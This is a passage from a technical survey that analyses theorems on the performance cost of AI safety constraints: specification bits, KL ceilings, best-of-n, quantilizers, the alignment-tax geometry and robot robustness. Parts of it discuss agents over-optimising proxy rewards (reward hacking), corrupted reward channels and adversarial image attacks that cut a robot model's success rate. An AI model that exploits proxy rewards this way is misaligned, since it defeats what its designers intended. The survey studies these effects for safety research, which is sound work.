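Nearly all of this information concerns outcomes that turn out to be unattainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had learned its environment, about eight bits would be enough to identify the first safe outcome among the attainable ones, provided people could recognise it as safe. The theorem doesn't apply to continual feedback, which Marklund and colleagues suggest as a possible remedy, or to an agent that optimises its proxy less thoroughly.

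The theorem is mainly about the effort of specifying a goal, but it also limits performance. In the same example, a designer who supplies only a million bits can't get an expected reward above about 0.28 from an agent that fully optimises the proxy. An uninformed policy, which needs no message, does better whenever V₀ is higher than that. The theorem therefore bounds the loss from one way of building an agent, not the capability lost by making an agent safe.

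### How many bits that is

The table gives the lower bound for a threshold of 0.5. The uninformed level is V̄ + σ̄/2, or V̄ in the simple case.

| Attainability of the most attainable outcome | Uninformed level 0.01 | Uninformed level one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 290 bytes | 1.1 kilobytes |
| One in a million | 290 kilobytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a trillion | 290 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |

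The bound depends far more on attainability than on the uninformed level. Lowering the uninformed level ten-thousandfold raises the bound less than fourfold. When attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short book. People who supplied this by choosing between two outcomes at a time would have to make at least 2.3 million choices, which is a lot but feasible for a large developer. If attainability were one in a trillion, they would need to make a million times as many.

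Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information required is prohibitive, but their conclusion depends on attainability, which nobody has measured for any real system.

For the coding agent, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But in the calculation above, the theorem requires only 2.33 bits for each entry in the plan. The bound covers the information needed to make the choice safe half the time, not a full description of the outcome. For the KL term to reach a terabyte, the uninformed level would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

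A level that low isn't absurd if an outcome is a terabyte of arbitrary data, since almost all such data would be gibberish. But a short rule could exclude most of the gibberish at once. The rewards would then be far from independent, and the theorem requires them to be independent.

### Outcomes that resemble one another

Real outcomes fall into groups whose members people value almost equally. Two futures for the grid that differ only in the wording of a log message are equally safe, so information about one also applies to the other. Theorem 2 covers an extreme version of this, in which outcomes are divided into known cells, with the same reward throughout each cell and independent rewards in different cells. The bound keeps the same form, but p becomes the agent's chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable cell.

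Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping outcomes into cells won't help much. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable in exactly the same environments, the chance of reaching the cell is no higher than the chance of reaching any one of them. The bound then stays at 2.3 million bits however large the cells are.

The bound can be much lower if the outcomes in a cell are attainable independently of one another. With a thousand outcomes per cell, each attainable with probability one in a million, the chance that at least one is attainable is about one in a thousand, and the bound falls to about 2,300 bits. With a million outcomes per cell, it falls to less than four bits. Even if each outcome is attainable with probability one in a trillion, the bound is again about 2,300 bits when each cell has a billion outcomes.

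The second assumption seems closer to the truth for the coding agent. An outcome includes the prompts that users will send and the data that will arrive. The agent can almost never reach an exact sequence of these because it doesn't control them, but most of the details don't affect whether the grid is safe. A cell such as "the grid keeps running and the agent changes nothing" covers an enormous number of sequences, and the agent can reach it in almost every environment. If p is 0.9 for that cell, the bound is only 2.6 bits.

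This means only that the theorem no longer shows that more than 2.6 bits are necessary; 2.6 bits may still be too few. In this example, though, the designer already knows that leaving the grid alone is about as safe as current practice, so a proxy that rewards inactivity would meet the safety threshold with a very short message, but it would make the agent useless. To show that safe and useful behaviour takes a prohibitive amount of information, a theorem would need a threshold above V₀ and a realistic model of how people's judgements about one outcome carry over to other outcomes.

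### Agreement among many people

Marklund and colleagues assume a single designer with settled preferences. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on M objectives. Each objective scores each of D possible states of the world from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which states are likely, and each has some private information. They agree once, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most τ with probability at least 1 − φ.

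The assumptions are deliberately generous. All the agents reason perfectly, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without noise. They also know what kind of information each of the others has. Nayebi gives three lower bounds on the number of bits they must exchange, for progressively narrower sets of protocols (rules for who sends what and when). The table omits constants, and ν measures how far apart the agents' starting beliefs are, from 0 to 1.

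| Protocols covered | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/τ) |
| Protocols that leave the agents' beliefs less than about half as far apart as at the start | MN² [ν + log(1/τ)] |
| Protocols that first establish shared starting beliefs in a particular way, with each bit changing likelihoods by a limited factor | MN² [Dν + log(1/τ)] |

The second bound is hardly stronger than the first. Since ν is at most 1, the extra term can't double the bound when τ is below one half. The third can be much larger because it grows with the number of states, but it holds only when the agents' private information fits together so that exactly one chain of overlapping possibilities links any two states.

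*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proves the first bound with a guessing problem. Each agent privately holds a random whole number from a large range, and the objective is proportional to the sum of all the numbers. Two agents who already know everyone else's numbers must still exchange at least log₂[(1 − φ)/(2τ)] bits to agree. With τ = 0.01 and φ = 0.1, this is about 5.5 bits. The proof then sums this minimum over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of agents and M objectives.

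The sum over pairs isn't justified if agents can pass on what they have heard. Each agent in a line could add its own number to a rounded running total and pass it on, and the last agent could send the final total back along the line. This takes about 2N log₂(N²/(2τ)) bits per objective. For 1,000 agents and τ = 0.01, that is about 51,000 bits, compared with 2.7 million from summing over pairs. The guessing problem therefore doesn't establish the factor N². Each agent must still reveal something about its own number, which supports a bound proportional to N.

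Even the published formula gives modest numbers for moderate N and M. With 10 agents and 1,000 objectives, adding up the pairs gives about 250,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, but the first bound supports this only if the number of objectives or agents is astronomical. The objectives in the proof are also unrelated, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next. Real values overlap, so people who agree about honesty probably already agree in part about fraud.

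Nayebi also proves that agents can reach agreement within on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(τ²φ²) messages. For two agents and one objective, with the same tolerances and ignoring constants, this is 128 million messages plus four per state, while the general lower bound is 5.5 bits. The bounds are close only for the third set of protocols, and even there the upper bound still includes its second term.

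For agents with limited computing power, the guaranteed time can be far longer. In one example with only two agents and loose tolerances, it exceeds the number of atoms in the universe, counted in computing steps. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so another might be much faster. Nayebi also shows that every protocol of the same type, in which agents estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, needs at least on the order of 1/ν samples in some cases. That number is enormous when the agents' beliefs differ only about an extremely rare state. But before they receive any private information, such agents already have almost the same expected score for any objective with values between 0 and 1. Taking too few samples therefore matters mainly when the rare state is so harmful that an average score is the wrong measure.

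Nayebi's bounds all measure the effort needed to reach agreement, and none limits how well a system can perform while its overseers still disagree. People whose estimates differ may still prefer the same action. If one person expects a plan to score 0.9, another expects 0.7, and both expect the alternative to score 0.2, they can choose the first plan without exchanging more information. Nayebi's framework can cover this case if the objective records only which action is best.

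## Proofs about restricted actions and policies kept close to a reference

Some safety rules limit what a system may do even after it has finished learning. A developer might remove actions, such as sending email or running code, or require the system to behave much like an earlier one that people already trust. We can often calculate how much such a rule reduces performance on the task at hand, without constructing a hard family of problems. If the system is pursuing the wrong objective, the rule can improve its performance.

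### Removing actions

Removing actions can lower performance because the best remaining action may be worse than the best action overall. Finding this value gap requires no information theory. The gap lasts as long as the actions are banned, unlike the loss from a limit that applies only during learning.

The other effect helps the learner by leaving it fewer actions to test. As in the bandit problems above, the worst-case regret with K actions over T rounds is of order √(KT). Suppose a designer cuts 100 actions to 4, and the learner plays 10,000 rounds with rewards between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants, regret falls from √(100 × 10,000) = 1,000 to √(4 × 10,000) = 200. This reduction of 800 is 0.08 per round, so the restriction gives a net gain if the value gap is below about 0.08.

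The saving per round is 8/√T, so it shrinks as the run gets longer and is only 0.008 in a run of a million rounds. A restriction with a value gap of 0.02 is a net gain in runs of up to about 160,000 rounds and a net loss in longer ones. The saving is also smaller if the removed actions are obviously bad, since a learner with all 100 actions would soon stop trying them.

A learner without the ban could have ignored the same 96 actions, so the gain comes from the knowledge of whoever chose the four to keep. Four actions picked at random would include the best one only 4% of the time.

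The worst case over all tasks gives no useful estimate of the value gap. For any action that a designer removes, there is a task in which that action earns 1 and every other action earns 0. The worst-case loss is therefore 1 per round, the full range of the reward, whether the removed action is launching a missile or printing a blank page.

Narrowing the class of tasks doesn't help much. If the class contains only tasks in which the removed actions are at most 0.05 better than the best remaining one, the worst-case gap is 0.05, which only restates the assumption. Finding out how much a ban reduces performance requires examining the tasks the system will face.

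### A ceiling on reward gain

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while limiting its KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the same model before this training. KL divergence here measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from the reference, whereas above it measured how easily two problems can be distinguished using data.

Let π be the new policy, π₀ the reference, and r a reward between 0 and 1. The expected reward equals the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the reward exceeds t. For each threshold, the two policies' probabilities differ by at most the total variation between them. The expected rewards therefore differ by at most the total variation too, and Pinsker's inequality gives

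reward under π − reward under π₀ ≤ TV ≤ √(KL(π, π₀)/2).

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives this argument for bounded rewards and extends it to other kinds of reward. When there are many prompts, the bound holds with the KL divergence averaged over them.

This ceiling on the gain becomes a floor on the capability cost. Suppose the reference scores 0.40, the best unconstrained policy scores 0.95, and a safety rule limits the KL divergence to 0.02 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The gain is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, so no permitted policy scores above 0.50, and

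capability cost ≥ 0.95 − (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.45.

This lower bound applies to the actual model and task. A developer can estimate the reference's score by sampling from it, and can replace 0.95 with any score that an unconstrained policy has reached. If a better unconstrained policy exists, the true capability loss is higher.

The floor is also nearly exact in this example. We can replace each reward with a coin toss that lands heads with probability equal to the reward. The reference policy's coin then lands heads 40% of the time. By the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between the new policy's coin and the reference's is at most 0.02 nats, which limits the new score to about 0.499. If each answer either passes or fails, a policy can reach this score by multiplying the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so the true capability cost is 0.451.

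The same inequality that limits how much the model can improve also limits how much of its existing ability it can lose. With a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, no score between 0 and 1 on the same prompts can fall by more than 0.10, whatever it measures.

### Scores near zero or one

The ceiling is loose when the reference almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If the reference passes only one test in a thousand, a limit of 0.02 nats gives a ceiling of about 0.101. The coin argument lowers this ceiling to about 0.012. If the unconstrained optimum is 0.95, the lower ceiling raises the proved minimum capability loss from 0.85 to 0.94.

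In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) trace the problem to summarising the difference between two distributions as one number. They replace the number with a curve that gives the highest possible score under the second distribution for each score under the first. To find the curve for all scores between 0 and 1, they rank outcomes by how many times more likely they are under the second distribution and count down from the highest ratio.

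In one of their examples, a classifier is tested on a population split 70%, 20% and 10% among three groups, then used on a population where the split is 40%, 20% and 40%. If it scored 0.5 in testing, total variation alone bounds its new score between 0.2 and 0.8, and the curve narrows that range to between 0.29 and 0.71.

### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the reference model writes n answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The method needs no further training of the language model, and its KL divergence from the reference has a simple limit. If no two answers tie, the winner's rank, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, has density nu^(n−1) at rank u. For a single answer the density is 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between these two distributions is

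KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Earlier work treated this as the exact divergence between best-of-n and the reference. Mroueh uses the data processing inequality to derive it as an upper bound under weaker assumptions, and shows when it is exact. The table applies it to the model that passes 40% of the time, assuming the reward model always scores passing answers above failing ones.

| Answers sampled (n) | Upper bound on KL, in nats | Ceiling on the score | Actual score |
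|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.81 | above 1 | 0.92 |

At n = 4 the ceiling exceeds 0.95, so it no longer proves any cost, although the model still scores 0.08 below the optimum. From n = 5 the ceiling is above the highest possible score. The ceiling is loose partly because all passing answers are equally good. These ties make the true divergence at n = 4 only 0.48 nats, and using that value would lower the ceiling to 0.89.

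For a rare behaviour, the total variation between the two policies is an even worse guide. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's answers is harmful. Best-of-16 can return a harmful answer only if at least one of the 16 samples is harmful, so the chance of a harmful answer is at most 1.6%. The total variation between best-of-16 and the reference can be as high as 0.78, so the upper bound from total variation alone can be about 78%.

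Reward models usually give scores with no upper limit, which the ceiling above doesn't cover. Mroueh proves that if the reference's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most √(2σ²KL). For best-of-10,000, this ceiling is about 4.05σ, close to the average gain of about 3.85σ when rewards are exactly normal. It is therefore much tighter than the ceiling for pass-or-fail rewards. A better algorithm can't exceed it. A larger gain at the same KL would require a reference whose rewards have heavier tails, meaning that it occasionally produces exceptionally good answers.

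### Long outputs

KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. If a model differs from its reference by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total reaches 0.72 nats after 72 tokens. For a reference that scores 0.40, the ceiling on the model's score is then 1, so the bound can't establish any loss of capability for longer answers. After 200 tokens, the ceiling is 1 for any reference score. Keeping a 1,000-token answer within 0.02 nats would allow an average of only 0.00002 nats per token.

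Much of the divergence in a long answer may come from changes of wording that don't affect the reward. For example, a model could use up a large KL allowance by switching from British to American spelling, without increasing its reward. The ceiling is calculated as if all the divergence went towards a higher score.

### The exact limit

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ceiling with the exact best trade-off for a given model and reward. It starts from the policy that maximises expected reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference. This policy multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

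Taking logarithms, ln(π/π₀) equals r/λ minus a constant. The average of the left side under π is KL(π, π₀), and its average under π₀ is −KL(π₀, π). Subtracting the second average from the first removes the constant and leaves

reward gain = λ × [KL(π, π₀) + KL(π₀, π)].

This is an equality, and no other policy with the same KL divergence from the reference gains more. A developer can estimate both the gain and the KL divergence without training the new policy, by sampling answers from the reference, scoring them and reweighting them by e^(r/λ). Repeating this for different values of λ gives the whole trade-off. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though small values of λ need more because a few high-scoring answers then dominate the average.

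They compared this limit with four methods on two tasks. A 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, and a 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every KL divergence they tested. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, stayed well below it, even after an extensive search for good settings.

PPO itself, rather than the KL limit, is therefore responsible for part of the reward that a PPO-trained model fails to gain. Best-of-n can avoid that loss, but it takes a lot of compute. At the highest KL divergences, getting close to the limit took nearly 10,000 answers per prompt, and the reward model had to score each one.

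### Quantilizers

All these results assume that the reward measures what people want. If it doesn't, a policy that earns less of it may be better. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the quantilizer for this situation and presented it at a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The agent has an estimate of how useful each action is and a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated usefulness and picks at random from the top share q of the base distribution. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

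Suppose actions also have costs that the estimate leaves out. Nobody knows these costs except that they are never negative. Taylor's theorem has two parts:

- The expected cost of a q-quantilizer is at most 1/q times the expected cost of acting according to the base distribution.
- Among all strategies that meet this limit for every possible cost function, the quantilizer has the highest expected usefulness.

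The proof considers a cost function that is nonzero for only one action. A strategy that chose this action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does would exceed the limit. Since the same argument applies to any action, every action's probability can be at most 1/q times its base probability. The best strategy under this constraint gives the most useful actions their maximum probability until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) restates the result as a guarantee that no other strategy can improve on.

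A KL limit protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. If the base distribution leads to a disaster once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000. A policy within 0.02 nats of the base distribution could do so about once in 350, because KL divergence is an average and a rare event adds little to it. Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer, since it can't make any answer more than n times as likely. But best-of-10 is somewhat less useful than a 0.1-quantilizer. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the answers it picks have an average estimate of 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the quantilizer.

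The next table uses the same example, except that the top 0.1% of actions by estimated usefulness have a side effect that does 20 units of harm. The estimate leaves out this harm.

| Share of actions sampled | Average estimated usefulness | Chance of the side effect | Average true usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the base distribution) | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.75 |
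| 1% | 0.995 | 10% | −1.0 |
| Only the top action | 1.00 | 100% | −19 |

The best share here is 20%, but a designer would need to know about the side effect to calculate it. Taylor's theorem guarantees only the limit on expected cost, and a limit of ten times the expected cost of ordinary actions gives little protection if those actions are already dangerous.

Repeated decisions are another weakness. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as the base distribution does. If the harms from each decision add up, the expected total is still at most ten times that of the base distribution. But if the harm comes from a combination of actions, such as a series of ordinary trades that together crash a market, the guarantee becomes almost worthless.

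*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related worst-case result for an agent whose observed rewards are false in corrupt states, which make up a share f of all states. The agent picks at random from the states with an observed reward of at least 1 − √f. If these make up at least a share √f of all states, then at most a share √f of them are corrupt. Even if the corrupt ones are worth nothing, the average true reward is at least (1 − √f)². With one corrupt state in 10,000, the agent loses at most about 0.02 out of a possible 1. In the worst case, an agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward loses nearly everything, because that state may be corrupt.

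### When less optimization does better

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Their theorem on specification complexity concerned an agent that optimises its proxy reward completely. Here the agent instead starts from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, which earns V₀ on average. It then chooses the mixture of policies that maximises

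pressure × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting mixture.

At zero pressure it keeps the starting mixture, and as the pressure rises it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy reward.

The theorem assumes that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others in the true environment. Under this assumption, for any K > 0, there are a proxy containing at most K bits about the true rewards and a level of pressure that together give the agent an expected true reward above V₀.

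This is plausible because raising the pressure slightly from zero changes the expected true reward by about the pressure times the covariance between proxy reward and true reward across the starting policies. If that covariance is positive on average, the agent does better than V₀. Suppose there are two policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows which is which, so V₀ is 0.5. A proxy that favours the better policy 60% of the time contains only 0.03 bits of information, but following it raises the expected reward to as much as 0.52.

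The theorem only establishes that a suitable proxy and level of optimisation pressure exist. It doesn't show how to find them, and the gain may be tiny. A developer with a particular proxy still has to find out how hard the agent can safely optimise it.

Experiments with language models also show the danger of optimizing a proxy reward too strongly. In work by Gao and colleagues that Mroueh discusses, the proxy reward kept rising as models moved away from the reference, but the reward the researchers treated as true eventually fell. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate how errors in the proxy cause this. If the proxy overrates an answer by one unit, the optimal policy for that proxy multiplies the answer's weight by an extra factor of e^(1/λ) before rescaling. This factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Averaging several reward models reduces their independent errors,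 but any error they all share remains.

The capability cost defined at the start is never negative because it compares the best possible methods. But many agents are built to optimise their proxy as far as they are allowed to. A constraint can improve such an agent's true performance, and the constraint's capability cost for that agent is then negative. In the example with the side effect, making the agent choose at random from the top 20% of actions raises its true result from −19 to 0.80. A researcher who measured only estimated usefulness would record a loss of 0.10.

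## Theorems that claim a safety cost for neural networks

The KL ceilings above apply to any policy that stays close to its reference, whatever kind of system implements it. Other papers claim limits specific to neural networks, and their titles refer to fundamental trade-offs or mathematical impossibility. Such a theorem shows that a capability loss is unavoidable only if it proves a lower bound on that loss for every method.

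### Fine-tuning with a safety penalty

Developers often fine-tune a safety-trained model on new data, such as computer code, to improve it at one task. This can weaken the safety training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, study two ways to limit the damage. In one, the developer adds safety examples and minimises

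loss on the task data + λ × loss on the safety data,

where λ is the weight on safety. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the desired answers. The capability gap is the model's loss on the task data minus the lowest possible loss. Their theorem about it is

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ Q(x) × KL(safety answers to x, task answers to x),

summed over the prompts x that appear in both data sets, where Q(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x.

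This is an upper bound, so it doesn't show that any loss is unavoidable. If no prompt appears in both data sets, the sum is zero and the theorem proves that the safety penalty causes no loss.

Suppose instead that both data sets contain only one prompt, the same in each. In the task data, 90% of responses answer it and 10% refuse, and in the safety data these proportions are reversed. With λ = 1, the theorem limits the capability gap to 1.76 nats. The model that minimises the combined loss refuses half the time and has a gap of 0.37 nats, so the bound is nearly five times the actual gap.

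In this example, it is easy to prove that any model that refuses the prompt at least half the time has a capability gap of at least 0.37 nats, however developers train it. But this floor comes from contradictory instructions for a single prompt, much like the value gap from banning an action. It doesn't apply to a model that has to refuse one kind of prompt and answer another. A small network might still lack the capacity to learn both sets of answers, but Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the model can reproduce all the target answers exactly.

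They also give an upper bound on the safety gap, which is the same measure for the original safety data. This bound shrinks as λ grows and as the safety examples used in fine-tuning become more like the original ones.

The other strategy uses no safety data and keeps the model's parameters within a distance R of their starting values. One theorem bounds the growth of the safety gap by an amount roughly proportional to R. Another guarantees that the capability gap shrinks by at least an amount that depends on how steeply the task loss falls at the start. As published, this guarantee applies even when R is zero and the model can't change, so it needs the extra condition that R is large enough. Both theorems again give upper bounds on a gap, which can't show where a trade-off frontier lies because a better method might make both gaps smaller. *The Deterministic Horizon* nevertheless cites the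 paper as characterising such a frontier.

In their experiments, Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on Orca, a general set of instructions with answers from GPT-4, which stood in for safety data. They then fine-tuned it on other data sets with λ between 0.1 and 0.9. Raising λ reduced the safety gap and increased the capability gap. Fine-tuning on code, which overlaps little with Orca, gave the smallest capability gap, as the theorem suggests. Limiting the distance R held back capability more than the penalty did. Because "safety" here means fitting a general instruction set, the results for these two training methods don't show how often the model refused harmful requests.

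### The angle between safety and capability

A language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, or vector, at each layer. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a capability to another, at an angle θ. Safety training shifts the vector by a distance of at most B. The safety gain is how far the shift goes along the safety direction, and the capability change C is how far it goes along the capability direction. The largest safety gain for a given C is then

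safety gain = C cos θ + sin θ × √(B² − C²).

Under these assumptions the formula is exact, because for every C between −B and B some shift achieves the value the formula gives. The table sets B to 1, and its last column shows cos² θ, which Young calls the tax rate.

| Angle | Capability change at the largest safety gain | Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
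| 0° | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 1 |

At 60°, the shift that most improves safety also raises capability by 0.5. At 90°, it leaves capability unchanged, so the safety tax disappears. Capability falls only when the angle is obtuse. By the formula, safety and capability rise together at angles near zero, although Young describes these as the hardest case, in which safety gains reduce capability by almost as much. The tax rate doesn't show whether capability rises or falls, because squaring the cosine removes its sign.

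These figures compare the model with its starting point. Capability cost, as defined earlier, compares it with what the best shift of the same size would achieve without a safety requirement, which is a capability gain of 1. At 60°, the capability cost is therefore 0.5 if the largest safety gain is required and zero if half of it is required. At 90°, the largest safety gain uses the whole shift, so the capability cost is 1. It falls to 0.13 if half of that gain is required.

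Young doesn't report a measured angle for any model. He proposes finding the two directions with probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors) and using them to predict, before safety training begins, which tasks will suffer. He also cites earlier methods that lost less than 1% on most benchmarks, which would fit an angle near 90°, but acknowledges that such results would fit any theoretical model that allows for anything from a full trade-off to none.

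The paper also predicts how the tax rate changes with a model's size. One part of the tax comes from unrelated capabilities sharing a limited number of dimensions. If 100 unrelated capabilities point in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, this part is about 100/4,096, or 0.024. It shrinks as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of capabilities grows as fast. The other part comes from overlap between the tasks themselves and remains at any size. Young suggests that persuasive and manipulative writing may overlap in this way because both depend on modelling the reader's beliefs. The amount of this overlap is an assumption of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular capability has an irreducible tax.

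Another of Young's theorems concerns two conflicting safety aims. It appears to show that holding a capability fixed can make them easier to combine, but Young rescales the gains after imposing the constraint. For example, suppose the two aims are at right angles, and the capability direction has a cosine of 0.5 with one and −0.5 with the other. Holding the capability fixed reduces the effective angle between the aims from 90° to about 71°. But in the original units, the largest gain that both aims can share is 0.71 with or without the constraint.

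The formula covers every shift of a given size, but not every method of making a model safe. It describes one average shift for all inputs, whereas a model could shift its vectors only for dangerous requests. It also assumes that small changes have proportional effects. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) finds a different pattern for steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations. Its theorems show that safety rises in proportion to the vector's size, while helpfulness falls with the square of that size. Halving the vector therefore halves the safety gain but cuts the helpfulness loss to a quarter, so small vectors reduce helpfulness only slightly.

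Some training methods are already designed to stay near the right angle. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) limits the first-order effect of safety training on a loss used as a proxy for general ability. But geometry alone may not predict how a model responds. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studied how models handle made-up names and found that the required strength of push ranged from 1 to 15 across three model families. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 had the same geometry but damped the push instead of amplifying it.

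### Robots under attack

Vision-language-action models control robots. They take a camera image and a written instruction and output a movement. An attacker who changes each colour value in the image by at most 16 out of 255 can reduce the success rate of one such model, OpenVLA-7B, from 95% to under 5%. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, claims that any defence against such attacks must give up capability. The theorem is

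I(A*; A) + [I(A; A′) − I(A; N)] ≤ H(A*) + I(X; X′).

Here X is the original image, N is the attacker's change, and X′ is the altered image. A* is the action an expert would take, and A and A′ are the robot's actions on the original and altered images. H is entropy, the average information needed to identify a random quantity. The first term on the left measures capability, and the bracket measures robustness.

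The proof bounds capability and robustness separately. Capability is at most H(A*), because the robot's action can't contain more information about the expert's action than the expert's action itself does. Robustness is at most I(X; X′), because by the data processing inequality the two actions can't share more information than the two images do. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

A sum of separate limits doesn't imply a trade-off. If pupils can score at most 100 in mathematics and 100 in history, their total can't exceed 200, but a pupil can still improve in both. Tai constructs a case that reaches both limits at once, in which the correct action is to copy the image and the noise is independent of the image. The theorem covers every policy, and this case shows that its bound can be tight. The case also shows that full capability and full robustness are compatible under these definitions.

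The definition of robustness is also questionable. If an attack always swapped a robot's left and right turns, the original action could still be worked out exactly from the attacked one, so the robot would score well. A robot that always did the same thing would score zero, even though it would be immune to attack.

Tai tested the inequality in 308 cases:

- In 252 cases, the robot was a simple linear model with normally distributed noise, for which exact formulas exist.
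- In 48 cases, OpenVLA-7B worked on four sets of tasks under attacks of four sizes, with three random seeds each.
- In four cases, the attacker didn't use the network's gradients.
- In four cases, Tai added up the terms over ten steps of a task.

The inequality held every time. In the 48 main OpenVLA cases, capability and robustness added up to between 3.6 and 10.6 nats. The limit was hundreds of times larger, averaging about 6,000 nats for the weakest attacks and 2,900 for the strongest.

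No policy could have exceeded a limit this high. OpenVLA's action consists of seven numbers, each with 256 possible values, so capability and robustness can each be at most 7 × ln 256, or 38.8 nats, and their sum can't exceed 78. The test would have given the same result for an excellent robot, a useless one or one with no defence. To show that the bound is tight for this task, Tai would need a policy that nearly reaches it.

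A second version of the bound replaces the images with the network's internal summaries of them. For changes of up to 8 out of 255, this lowers the limit to between 86 and 142 nats, still more than 78. Tai reports that training on attacked images usually lowers accuracy on normal ones by 5–15%, so defences may well reduce accuracy. The theorem doesn't explain that loss, because it also allows a defence that loses no accuracy.

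### Too complex to be safe

Another group of arguments concludes that safe networks can't be useful at all. *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) considers types of network that can approximate any continuous function if they are large enough. Many of them use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a different linear function in each. More neurons allow more complex behaviour but also create more boundaries between regions, and Yao treats inputs near a boundary as potential catastrophes. Yao cites adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an input causes a large error, as evidence that networks are unstable there.

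Yao's main formula for large networks gives the share of unstable inputs as at least

1 − exp(−aC/r^(d−1)),

where C is the number of neurons or parameters, r the size of the change to the input, d the number of input dimensions and a a constant. With two input dimensions and r = 0.001, Yao calculates that at most 1% of inputs are unstable only if C is below about 0.00003. A single neuron exceeds this limit about 35,000 times over. By this standard, even a one-neuron rule that switches off a heater above a set temperature is too complex to be safe.

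The formula can't be right, because it gives more unstable inputs as r gets smaller. One layer of 100 neurons with two inputs has at most 100 straight boundaries. In a disc of radius 1, the points within 0.0001 of any of these boundaries cover at most 1.3% of the area, but the formula gives nearly 100%.

Being near a boundary isn't dangerous in itself either, because a ReLU network's output changes slope there but doesn't jump. The proof doesn't connect boundaries to harmful outputs, so it doesn't show that harm is unavoidable. The claim that the smallest useful network is larger than the largest safe one depends on the same formula, so it fails too.

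Yao acknowledges that training favours stable regions of the parameter space and that most ordinary inputs cause no trouble. As Yao says, this gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, but the lack of a guarantee is much weaker than a proof that every useful network must fail.

### Too rare to find

In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao argues that safe policies are so rare that training can't find them. One theorem counts the 2^(2^m) functions that assign a yes or no to every string of m bits. If only one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536 when m is 4, and it shrinks extremely fast as m grows.

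The count depends on only one function being safe. With four bits there are 16 possible inputs. If only two of them are dangerous, any function that gives the safe answer to those two is safe, whatever it outputs for the other 14, so a quarter of all functions are safe.

Even if only one function were safe, its rarity wouldn't show that training can't produce it, because training doesn't draw functions at random. Of the 2^1,024 possible yes-or-no functions on ten-bit numbers, only one correctly identifies the even numbers. A single neuron can learn it from a modest number of examples, because the answer depends only on the last bit. If rarity ruled out learning, networks couldn't learn arithmetic or grammar either.

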